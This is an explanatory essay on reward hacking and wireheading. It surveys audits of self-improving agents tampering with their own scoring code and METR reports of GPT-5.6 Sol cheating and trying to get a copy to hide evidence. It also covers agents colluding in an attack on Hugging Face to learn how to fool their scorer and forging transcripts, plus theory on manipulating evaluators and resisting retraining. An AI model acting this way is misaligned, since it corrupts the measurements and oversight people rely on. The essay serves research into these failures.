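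The 2024 study supports calling cheating "highly generalizable" only in the sense that a model cheats in many new situations, not that it cheats often in each of them. Its model progressed from flattery to rewriting its reward function, but it rewrote the function very rarely.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude from their experiments in text-based grid worlds that reward hacking is a structural result of training capable models on imperfect measures, and that better exploration may not be enough to fix it. However, their boat-racing models learned to use a trick that earned reward in the same environment. This shows that training can make cheating persist, but not that cheating spreads to situations where it has never been rewarded.

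### Agents that edit their own evaluation code

Some AI agents now have regular access to the code that scores them. A language model usually acts through a harness, a program that manages its tools, memory and workflow. A self-improving agent repeatedly edits its own harness, tests each new version on some tasks and keeps the versions that score well. The harness may contain the code that calculates and records those scores, so an edit can raise the score without improving the agent.

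*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) classifies edits that tamper with an agent's harness by where they occur and which of seven obligations they violate. An edit can affect how the harness runs an agent, evaluates it, selects the best version, records results or passes information to later versions. The obligations include measuring the stated quantity, recording results faithfully, staying within permitted access and running all required tests. In one example, two lines hidden among harmless changes overwrite the agent's accuracy with 1.0 before the harness saves it. This edit affects recording and violates the obligation to record results faithfully.

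That example is reward function tampering, because it changes the score after the harness has calculated it. An edit that falsified the results used in the calculation would be input tampering. The classification also covers some edits that are neither, such as one that only gives an agent access to files it shouldn't use.

Wang and colleagues applied this scheme to published records from four self-improving systems and ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents edit their shared workspace. The sample size, inferred from the rates and totals, was about 890 iterations, each a single round of edits.

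| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 |

In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation code. In ADAS, the largest share, 42%, concerned the code that runs the agent.

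These rates are based on the judgements of another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. To measure its reliability, Wang and colleagues had a different model insert matched pairs of edits into real code changes, one that tampered and one that served a similar purpose legitimately. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the legitimate ones. An iteration can contain many edits, and if Luna judged ten harmless ones independently, it would have about a 48% chance of flagging at least one. Ordinary edits may be easier to judge than ones designed to resemble tampering, and Luna also misses real cases, so the true rates could be higher or lower than those in the table.

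By design, the audit classifies edits without considering the agent's intent or whether the edit benefited the agent, so a careless change that skips some tests counts the same as a deliberate one. The audit therefore shows that these systems' scores are often unreliable, but not that four out of five edits by ADAS were attempts to obtain reward.

Edits that inflate the score are a concern whatever the agent intended, because they can persist. The final best versions of HyperAgents contained an average of 5.2 findings, and those of DGM contained 3.5. Some had entered within the first ten iterations and remained through runs of 80 to 100. When a system selects versions by score, removing an edit that inflates the score gives a version no advantage.

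### Cheating on METR's tests

Cheating has become common enough to interfere with estimates of what leading models can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy prohibited by the task. In the basic set-up it uses for comparisons, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated.

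The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates reliable.

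In METR's examples, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. This is closest to reward gaming, because the scorer and its inputs stayed intact and a correct answer was still correct, even though the model hadn't found it in the way the task required. METR was measuring the model, not training it, so the model evidently already had a tendency to cheat before the tests. The rate of cheating may also depend on the test, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how much a model cheats.

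METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggests that people would also detect more dangerous tendencies. A future model that misbehaved less might worry METR more if it had learned to avoid detection. METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. In 2024, Anthropic had considered such awareness rare without special training or prompting. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR writes that this didn't change its conclusions.

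### An attack aimed at the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given weakness to break into software. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

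METR judged that the attack was aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers. The agents had already found a general way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read the transcripts of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI hadn't included this check, so as far as METR could tell, submitting the answers would have worked.

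The agents considered making their transcripts misleading, which would have been input tampering, and interfering with the scoring process, which would have been reward function tampering. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly a way to gather information for these plans. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the reason agents gave most often for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records that agents had deliberately created, but all of these were small tests. The investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the original source of the transcripts.

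This conduct fits the incentive arguments well when the agent's task was impossible. Honest work couldn't earn a pass, so even a small chance of fooling the scorer was better, as long as the agent gave no weight to the rules or to the harm it might do. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which fits less well with an agent that wants only a high score for itself. But many of them expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

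The incident mainly involved an unusually persistent internal OpenAI model, and Greenblatt attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is evidence about these two models in particular. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though METR acknowledges that these agents were often unreliable. Even so, the models' stated reasons are much more direct evidence of interest in a scorer than a high score would be.

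### Choosing an input for its own sake

Neither these experiments nor any other known study found a language model choosing a simulated environment for the experiences it would have there. The models cheated to get a score, or perhaps out of habit, but they didn't give up an accurate view of the world for a more pleasant false one.

The nearest result is in the Center for AI Safety's 2026 project *AI Wellbeing*, which created "euphorics", texts and images designed to be as attractive as possible to a particular model. To make an image, the researchers started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels so that the model preferred it more strongly. The finished images still look like noise to people, but models described them as showing kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a baby.

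*AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a guide to the research, describes a test in which a model chose among four options and had to learn by trial and error what each one led to. One led to euphoric images, two to ordinary images that were pleasant or unpleasant, and one to images designed to repel the model. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

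The models sought out an input that had no further use to them, which is some evidence that they valued observations. But the study doesn't involve any of the three kinds of tampering, because the models weren't misleading a reward function. They also didn't have to sacrifice accuracy, since they didn't rely on any of the pictures to observe the world. The researchers designed the images using the models' own choices between pairs of options, so it isn't surprising that the models kept choosing them. An image made for one model had little or no effect on others, which suggests that it exploited a peculiarity in how that model compares images.

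In contrived settings, models preferred a euphoric text to saving a human life. The text described sunlight, fresh bread and the laughter of friends. This recalls Nozick's experience machine, but the models were comparing two descriptions and wouldn't receive either outcome. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that models expecting more euphorics in return were more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse. According to the guide, compliance with unsafe requests usually rose by less than 10 percentage points.

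It is also unclear whether these preferences have anything to do with experience. In Gioino's article, the philosopher Jeff Sebo points out that a model may be playing a character and expressing what a helpful assistant would feel. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that existing tests don't adequately distinguish states that work like pleasure or pain from preferences, value judgements and role-play. For many of its measurements, the Center for AI Safety gave a model transcripts of two conversations, presented as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. The model could answer by judging which conversation was more pleasant for an assistant in general.

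Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in a virtual environment and their choice of conversation topics. Stated preferences and behaviour often agreed, but less so in some models and conditions, and changes to the set-up altered the responses. The experiment placed the models in the virtual environment, so it didn't test whether they would choose it over observing the world outside.

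A direct test would give a model a task and let it choose between accurate reports of its surroundings and more agreeable false ones that make it do worse at the task. Researchers would have to avoid rewarding either choice during training, or the result might show only which choice they had reinforced.

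## Rewards based on beliefs about the world

If an agent's observations affect its reward only as evidence about the world, the agent should gain nothing by faking them. In 2012, Hibbard developed this idea in reply to Ring and Orseau, whose reward seeker and goal seeker computed utility from observations alone. His agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from the model. It does not use the delusion box because its model predicts that the box will change only what the agent observes.

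### Hibbard's two steps

In the first step, the agent looks for the single program *q* that best explains its history *h*:

λ(*h*) = the program *q* with the largest P(*h*|*q*) · ρ(*q*).

P(*h*|*q*) is the probability that program *q* would produce the observations in *h* in response to the agent's actions, and ρ(*q*) is the program's prior weight, which is higher for shorter programs. Hibbard's agent chooses a single program, which may include random events, whereas AIXI averages over many.

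The program has internal states that the agent doesn't observe directly, such as a car's true position. In the second step, the agent considers each possible history *z* of these states and computes

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z*|*h*, *q*) · *u*_*q*(*h*, *z*), summed over all *z*.

The agent therefore averages over what might be true, given everything it has seen and done. Suppose the car with the faulty GPS receiver has learned that the exploit changes the reading but doesn't move the car. A history in which it uses the exploit and then reads "station" has a utility of 0, because the car is certainly still at the depot. The calculation has to include the agent's actions because, without a record of having used the exploit, the car would take the same reading as evidence that it had arrived.

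Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples and no general proof. In the simpler one, the agent can directly observe a true-or-false value in its environment. The value stays the same for four steps, and then the environment draws a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the current value, and it can replace its observation with any other. If it watches the value, it can choose correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always fakes its observation, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5.

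The example proves a little less than it seems to, because the agent needs to look only once after each draw. It could fake its observations on the other three steps and still average 0.875. Faking doesn't help the agent, but it does harm only when the agent misses information it would have used. Hibbard acknowledges an extreme case of this, in which an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment can predict everything without looking and no longer has a reason to avoid the box.

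The agent also judges the future by its present model, which matters if the car could exploit the fault and then erase its memory of doing so. Afterwards, it would believe that it was at the station. An agent that maximised its own future confidence would choose this plan, but Hibbard's agent predicts that it would be at the depot with a false belief, and values the plan at 0. Hibbard explains his own refusal to take methamphetamine the same way. He predicts from his present model of the world that addiction would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

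The agent might instead rewrite its utility function so that faking observations became worthwhile. Hibbard proves that it won't if its discount factor is constant, the environment can't read or write its program, and it modifies itself only when that is a strict improvement. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent computes utility, so an agent that values its observations would also keep its utility function.

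### The experience machine

Humans face a similar choice in Nozick's thought experiment, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. They would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, but they would believe that everything was really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse, because they want to do certain things and not just experience doing them.

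Someone who ranks futures by their observations should enter the experience machine if they trust it to keep working. They should refuse if they compute utility as Hibbard's agent does, because their present model predicts that the novel and the friend won't exist. But refusing doesn't prove that a person cares about reality, since they might refuse because they dislike giving up the life they have.

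The philosopher Felipe De Brigard separated these explanations by asking people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. A concern for reality should make them leave, whereas a preference for the status quo should make them stay, and many chose to stay. Dan Weijers, another philosopher, tried to remove the status quo by asking what would be best for a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. Opinion was much more evenly divided than on Nozick's original question.

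These results make refusing the machine weaker evidence that people care about reality, but they don't show that people value only their experiences. A woman who learns that she has spent her life in a machine may have friends and work that exist only inside it. She might stay because she cares about those friends, or because her idea of a friend no longer applies to anyone outside. An artificial agent could face the same difficulty when its model of the world changes.

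### Rewarding a history

Everitt and colleagues test belief-based reward on their grid of rocks and diamonds. In this grid, an agent rewarded based on its latest observation earns the most by taping fake diamonds to its lens.

One possible solution is to compute reward from the whole history. In this grid, the reward function could give the agent reward only if it takes one step up, steps to the right, and then stops, which is the best way to gather diamonds. An agent that walked to the tile with the fake diamonds would get no reward, however many diamonds it saw.

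Everitt and colleagues use the same construction to prove that a suitable reward function exists for any task that some deterministic policy reliably performs. A deterministic policy specifies exactly one action after each history, so the reward function can compare every action in the history with the policy's choice and stop giving reward as soon as one differs. The agent then gets the most reward by following the policy, which performs the task.

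The proof is little help in finding a useful reward function. A designer who already knew the right policy could program the agent to follow it and wouldn't need rewards. In practice, designers want a function that detects success and leaves the agent to find an efficient way of achieving it. The proof also assumes that a reliable policy exists, which is not guaranteed. In an unfamiliar or random environment, no policy can respond to what is happening unless the observations contain some information about it.

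History-based rewards don't prevent reward function tampering either. If the agent replaces the function, the original can no longer penalise it for doing so. Designers would also have to protect the function itself in some other way.

### Rewarding a belief

A belief-based reward depends on a summary of the agent's history instead of the full history. An agent that plans with a predictive model usually keeps such a summary, called a belief state, which contains what the model needs to predict future observations. The belief state might be a list of probabilities for the hidden states or the internal state of a neural network. Everitt and colleagues follow Hibbard's suggestion and use the belief state as the input to the reward function.

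In the grid, whether a diamond is real or fake affects what the agent will see later. A fake stays in the same part of the view wherever the agent goes and disappears if the agent tries to add a fifth, whereas a real diamond stays on its tile until the agent pushes it. To predict future observations well, the model has to track real diamonds separately from fakes. A reward function that counts only the real diamonds in the belief state therefore gives no reward for fakes on the lens.

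A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can. The belief state is more practical, though, because it is shorter and already contains everything the agent uses to plan. Everitt and colleagues leave open which kind of reward function is easier to design or train.

### Whether the agent protects its model

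Two predictive models can represent the same belief in different ways. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model represents this as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If a fixed reward function bases reward on the first number, replacing one model with the other reverses the agent's goal, although nothing in the world has changed.

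Suppose the first number is meant to be the probability that a diamond is in the goal area, and the designers are about to retrain the model in a way that swaps the numbers. Before the retraining, the agent expects to earn 0.9 per step. Afterward, it would earn the most by keeping the diamond out of the goal area, which is worth only 0.1 per step by its present standard. With 20 steps left, retraining would reduce its total by that standard from 18 to 2, so the agent would give up any amount of reward less than 16 to prevent it.

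Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of designing an agent for this situation. Both designs judge future events by the current predictive model, so neither agent could gain by making its model believe something pleasant. They differ in what the agent assumes about its own later choices:

- An agent that considers the inconsistency predicts that it will later act on whatever model it has then. It may want to preserve its current model, or to make sure that any change to the model comes with a matching change to the reward function.
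- An agent that ignores the inconsistency plans as if all its later actions will come from its current model. Under that assumption, changing the model has no effect on what it does later, so it has no incentive to cause or prevent a change.

These claims hold when the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines could read the model and respond to it, the agent might have an incentive to change the model to influence their response.

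For designers who expect to improve the model, the agent that ignores the inconsistency is safer, since it won't resist retraining. But it plans on the false assumption that its model won't change, so it may begin a long task that it will abandon after a change, and it has no reason to protect the model from accidental damage.

### What a model of the sensors may leave out

Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve the problem of input tampering only under certain conditions:

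- The history must contain enough information to show progress on the task.
- The belief state must represent that progress.
- The reward function must interpret the belief state correctly.

A model trained only to predict its sensors may not meet any of the requirements for a belief-based reward. Suppose a robot has to keep a vaccine cold, but it has only a camera, and a spoiled vial looks the same as a good one. If nothing the camera shows ever depends on the temperature, the robot's observation history contains no evidence about it, and neither does its belief state. A reward function can help when evidence is available but the agent hasn't collected it. If the robot could check a thermometer, for example, rewarding it only once its beliefs clearly show success would give it a reason to do so.

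Even if the history contains the right information, the model may discard it. Training rewards accurate predictions of future observations, so it favors retaining a fact only if some possible future observation depends on it. In the grid, the agent can always clear its view by adding a fifth fake, and it would then see where the real diamonds are. If the tape were permanent, no later image would depend on the real diamonds, and the model could lose that information without predicting less accurately. Its belief state might then contain only the pictures. Belief-based rewards therefore seem to offer less protection against irreversible tampering, which is also the kind that would be hardest for designers to correct.

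Rare evidence causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose the difference between a diamond and a replica affects one image in 10,000, and a model that ignores it loses one bit of accuracy on that image. The average loss is only 0.0001 bits per image, so training may instead use the model's limited capacity for something that affects every image, such as the lighting. The model that best predicts the sensors can therefore still be wrong about things people care about, such as whether the diamond is real.

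Hibbard considers an inaccurate model a more basic danger than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Likewise, an agent that mistakes a replica for a diamond would collect replicas without intending to deceive itself.

The remaining condition can fail even if the agent's beliefs are accurate. If the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can earn reward by getting into situations that produce those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent has no incentive to change its model, the relationship between its beliefs and the world remains stable, so people could interpret the beliefs "at least in principle". Doing so in practice is an open research problem.

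### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center named this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The system may represent the theft internally, because it can predict what both the thief and the camera will do. The problem is how to find out from the system's internal state whether the diamond is still there.

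They could train a second program, a reporter, to answer that question. They need to train it on cases where they know the right answer, which are mostly cases where the camera can be trusted. In those cases, "Is the diamond there?" has the same answer as "Would someone watching the camera think the diamond is there?" A reporter that learns to answer the second question makes no mistakes in training, but it fails when a thief fools the camera. Cohen's agent faced the same ambiguity when it had to decide whether its reward came from the number on the box or the number the camera recorded.

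Hibbard's proposal depends on algorithms that can match the designers' descriptions of what they care about, given in words, pictures or other specifications, to structures in the model that the agent has learned. He assumes that such algorithms exist and doesn't discuss how they would work. Finding the right structure is easy in his examples because the models have only a handful of true-or-false variables. It would be harder in a large neural network, which has no variable labelled "diamond".

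### Measurement tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at the non-profit Redwood Research based an experiment on the vault scenario. Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a result look good. The researchers asked whether a model that can predict the measurements also contains information that would reveal when they are false.

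Each example in their datasets consists of a text and several yes-or-no measurements. In the trusted examples, people know the measurements are correct. The untrusted examples include fake positives, in which every measurement is positive but the desired outcome didn't occur. A detection technique can use the texts and measurements, but not the truth about the untrusted examples.

In the diamond dataset, each text is a short Python program, and the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A robber and a protector each run a few commands. The program then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness in the vault, and checks whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints the vault's contents. In one fake positive, the robber removed the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness is still there and the protector overwrote the other two measurements. The training data contain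 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives.

A technique's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The researchers also trained a model on the true answers to see how well a detector could do if people knew them.

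Roger and colleagues first trained each model to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of extracting the truth from it. Most of these use a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input:

- Probing for evidence of tampering trains the probe to recognise examples in which the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests that someone has tampered with some of them.
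- Dirtiness probing trains it to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look the least like trusted examples.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains the probe on trusted examples with what remains.

Exclusion fine-tuning instead retrains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, leaving out some of the untrusted examples.

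| Dataset | Desired outcome | Example of a fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the vault | The vault prints "Diamond" after a theft | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets a profit target | The AI forges the bank's website | All three kinds of probing beat the baselines, but remained far from perfect |
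| Text properties | A text meets a particular condition | Another condition leads to similar changes in the text | Probing for tampering and dirtiness probing beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | The program is wrong but passes every test | The simple baselines did better than the new techniques |

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the four techniques come close to the detector trained on the true answers for the diamond dataset. Either way, the results show that a model trained to predict measurements can contain usable information about tampering, and that no single technique extracted it reliably from every dataset. On function correctness, the models had trouble predicting even the measurements, so weak models may explain the failure there more than poor techniques do.

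The datasets also make detection easier in some respects than it would be with a capable agent. The researchers created the discrepancies themselves and didn't train an AI to tamper. Probing for evidence of tampering requires cases in which only some measurements are false, and an agent that tampered with every measurement or none would provide no such cases. The experiment also included nothing that tried to fool the detector. If a detector misses 1% of fake positives, an agent that can predict the detector's output and considers 1,000 ways of tampering should find about ten that would go undetected. Using the detector as a reward function would give the agent a reason to look for them.

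Other experiments have tested whether a model's internal activity reveals knowledge that is missing from its answers. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), Mallen and co-authors trained "quirky" language models in 2023 to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes of the models' middle layers often found correct knowledge, regardless of the models' final answers. In 2025, Cywiński and co-authors trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it.

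These are encouraging signs for belief-based rewards because they suggest that a model's knowledge can be separate from its output. But *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) still describes ELK as a key problem. It argues that hidden knowledge has been so easy to extract from earlier test models that success with them doesn't tell us much about more capable ones.

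### When the model changes

A reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly today may not do so after the agent learns more. Hibbard distinguishes three situations by how much designers know about the environment. In chess, they know it completely and can define utility on a model they have written. If they know nothing about it, they can't define a model-based utility function at all. The physical world is in between, because designers know that it contains people, buildings and money, but the agent must learn the details.

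Hibbard's example of a specification is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent's model may contain no structure that matches this description, or several, and further learning can change which structure matches. Hibbard says that an agent without a match may fail or may keep learning to try to find one.

The difficulty is greater when a better model uses different concepts. Suppose an agent values diamonds, and its early model represents them as solid objects. A later model might predict everything more accurately but describe the world only as particles, with no object called a diamond. Nothing in that model would then correspond to what the utility function is supposed to value. If every future therefore received the same utility, the agent would have no preference between them.

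The agent could look for the closest match, but "closest" is ambiguous. One pattern of particles might correspond to a diamond's crystal structure, and another to whatever makes the camera show a diamond. Both would fit the agent's experience from when its camera worked properly. If the agent chose the pattern that explained the camera image, it would begin to value its observations after all, even though no one had tampered with its reward function.

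In theory, designers could avoid this by assigning a utility function to every possible model in advance, including whichever one turned out to be right. But the real world is probably too complicated for any model the agent can use, so the agent would only ever apply these functions to approximations. It would choose the approximations that best predict its observations, and these might not represent diamonds accurately.

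Hibbard's approach is more plausible for an agent in a familiar setting, such as a warehouse, where its designers can check that the specifications still match the right things. It is less secure for an agent that learns concepts its designers don't have.

### Corrupting the people who supply the values

Designers could have the agent learn what people value instead of specifying every valuable object themselves. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) considers an agent that uses its model to simulate people. The simulated people look at a possible future and assign it a value, and the agent combines these values into its utility function.

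This gives the agent a new way to raise its utility. It could change people so that they are easier to please, or create new people who are. The agent could do this with entirely correct beliefs about the world, and the people really would approve of what they saw. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator, because the people generate the agent's rewards.

The designers therefore have to decide which values should count. If the agent uses the values people hold at each moment, it can adapt as they change their minds, but it also has an incentive to change them. If it uses the values people held at some fixed time, it gains nothing by changing them, but it may end up serving wishes that everyone has abandoned. Updating the fixed time occasionally doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would choose its actions by the old values and might try to remove the code that performs the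 update.

Hibbard's answer is to use up-to-date values but give no credit for actions that make people easier to please. To evaluate a past action, the agent compares two judgements of the same events:

δ(*n*) = the value according to people at a later time *n* − the value according to people just before the action.

Because the events are the same, a positive δ means that people's standards have changed. Suppose people would value an outcome at 0.4 before the agent drugs them and at 0.9 afterwards. Then δ is 0.5, and the agent assigns the action a value of 0. Under Hibbard's strictest rule, the agent assigns 0 if δ is positive at any later time. His looser rules require only that δ isn't positive on average, or that it doesn't tend to rise.

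The strict rule would also rule out many harmless actions. If an agent gives someone music lessons and the person comes to enjoy concerts more, δ is positive. The formula also doesn't distinguish changes the agent caused from shifts in taste that may happen for unrelated reasons, and a small increase at one later time would cancel the value of everything the agent had done just before. The looser rules tolerate such changes better, but an agent could satisfy them by balancing a large increase at one time with decreases at others.

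The agent applies these rules only to its past actions, and has to learn from them which future actions to avoid. It will recognise a new way of manipulating people as similar to an old one only if its model generalises well enough. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will always do so, and thinks designers may have to settle for estimating the probability.

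## Keeping the evaluation out of the agent's reach

Belief-based rewards change what the agent is rewarded for. Designers can instead leave the agent's aims unchanged and try to prevent its actions from influencing its evaluation. Most of these designs protect one part of the evaluation process but leave another exposed.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent adds up whatever its reward function will pay at each future step. If Θ_*t* is the reward function in force at step *t*, an agent that is planning at step *k* maximises

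Σ R(*s*_*t*; Θ_*t*), summed over future steps *t*,

and it can raise this sum by changing Θ_*t*. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent instead maximises

Σ R(*s*_*t*; Θ_*k*),

so the reward function it has now judges every future step. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program that Ring and Orseau expected to use the delusion box anyway.

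The car with the faulty GPS receiver shows why both can be right. Suppose the car could also replace its reward function with one that always returns 1.

| Plan | Value to an ordinary reward maximiser | Value under today's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the station | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Stay at the depot and rewrite the reward function | 1 | 0 |
| Stay at the depot and exploit the GPS fault | 1 | 1 |

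The car no longer has an incentive to rewrite the function, because today's function gives no reward for the reading "depot". It has as much incentive as before to use the GPS exploit, because today's function gives a reward of 1 for the reading "station" and receives no other input. To remove both incentives, designers would have to combine this method with something like belief-based rewards.

The method also doesn't determine how the agent responds when people correct its reward function, much as belief-based rewards don't determine how it responds to changes to its model. In the grid where the reward function wrongly rewards rocks, an agent that accounts for the effect of a correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores that effect walks past the user, who corrects the function's weights, and the agent then gathers diamonds as intended.

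As with the predictive model, even an agent that ignores corrections may want to change its reward function if others can read the function, for instance to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The guarantee also requires the reward function to score the state of the world and not the reward function in force at the time. Everitt and colleagues derive these results from causal diagrams and leave experimental tests to later work.

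An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them. Alternatively, the agent can predict which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximise that function. In the grid, the harmless policy walks to the user and stays there. The agent predicts that the user would then have chosen to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds and gains nothing by stepping on the switches. But it needs a good causal model to make this prediction, and it may ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. It may also have an incentive to learn more about that hypothetical reward function, possibly by unpleasant means such as interrogating the user.

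### When each state reports only its own reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study what an agent can learn if its observed reward may be wrong in some states. Each state *s* has a corruption function C_*s*, and

observed reward in *s* = C_*s*(intended reward in *s*).

One example is a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. In that state, the corruption function C_*s* turns any intended reward into an observed reward of 1.

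Without further assumptions, no agent can reliably do well. Every world has a mirror world in which each intended reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects an intended reward of 90 over 100 steps in one world, it collects 10 in the other. A robot that distrusts the shower and bakes cakes instead might be in the world where the reward for baking cakes is the false one.

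Regret is the amount of intended reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its actual world. The formal result is that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible regret.

Even when at most two states are corrupt, an ordinary reward maximiser can lose nearly all of the available reward, as Everitt and colleagues show by constructing such worlds. An agent that uses observed reward only as evidence of intended reward can lose just as much, because it still settles on whichever state looks best and cannot check whether that state is corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the loss can reach 0.99 per step.

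The agent can't check whether a state's reward is corrupted because it learns that reward only while it is in that state. Decoupled feedback removes this restriction by letting the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. For example, a person could tell a robot in the kitchen the true reward for standing in the shower, and a short circuit in the shower wouldn't affect that conversation.

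Consider a house with three rooms, where intended rewards are 0 or 1 and the robot knows that at most one room corrupts its feedback. In each room, it receives these reports about all three:

| Where the robot is | Reward of the kitchen | Reward of the hall | Reward of the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With ordinary feedback, the robot gets only each room's report about itself: 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 1 for the shower. At most one report is wrong, which leaves four possibilities. The kitchen and the shower each have an intended reward of 1 in three of the four, so the robot has no reason to prefer the kitchen to the shower. With all nine reports, it can take a majority vote and conclude that only the kitchen is worth 1, because any other answer would mean that both the kitchen and the hall were corrupt.

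Suppose at most *q* states are corrupt. The agent can learn every intended reward if it can get reports about each state either in a state known to be safe or in more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, at most *q* of the reports are wrong, so the correct ones outnumber them. If two rooms could be corrupt and none were known to be safe, the robot would need reports about each room from five different rooms.

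Everitt and colleagues think that some realistic sources of feedback could meet this condition. Stories can describe any situation, and the agent can receive them in many places. People can also evaluate situations carefully while the agent is back in the laboratory. An agent that learns by watching a person act is less secure because it mostly learns about states close to its current one.

The proof assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption never changes. If a robot's camera showed it the kitchen while it stood in the shower, the robot would treat a corrupt report as reliable. Because of these assumptions, Everitt and colleagues leave the delusion box as an open problem.

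### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that receives only ordinary feedback can still reduce the damage by not seeking the highest reward. A maximiser tends to seek the states where an error inflates the reward most. Everitt and colleagues adopt Jessica Taylor's idea of a quantilising agent, which instead chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward reaches a threshold δ.

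Suppose at most *q* of *n* states are corrupt and *m* states reach the threshold. A random choice then finds an uncorrupted state with a probability of at least 1 − *q*/*m*, and that state is worth at least δ. If good states are common enough that *m* is at least (1 − δ)*n*, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(*q*/*n*). It guarantees an average intended reward of at least

(1 − √(*q*/*n*))².

This is about 0.94 with one corrupt state in a thousand, but it would be about 0.18 with one in three, as in the house.

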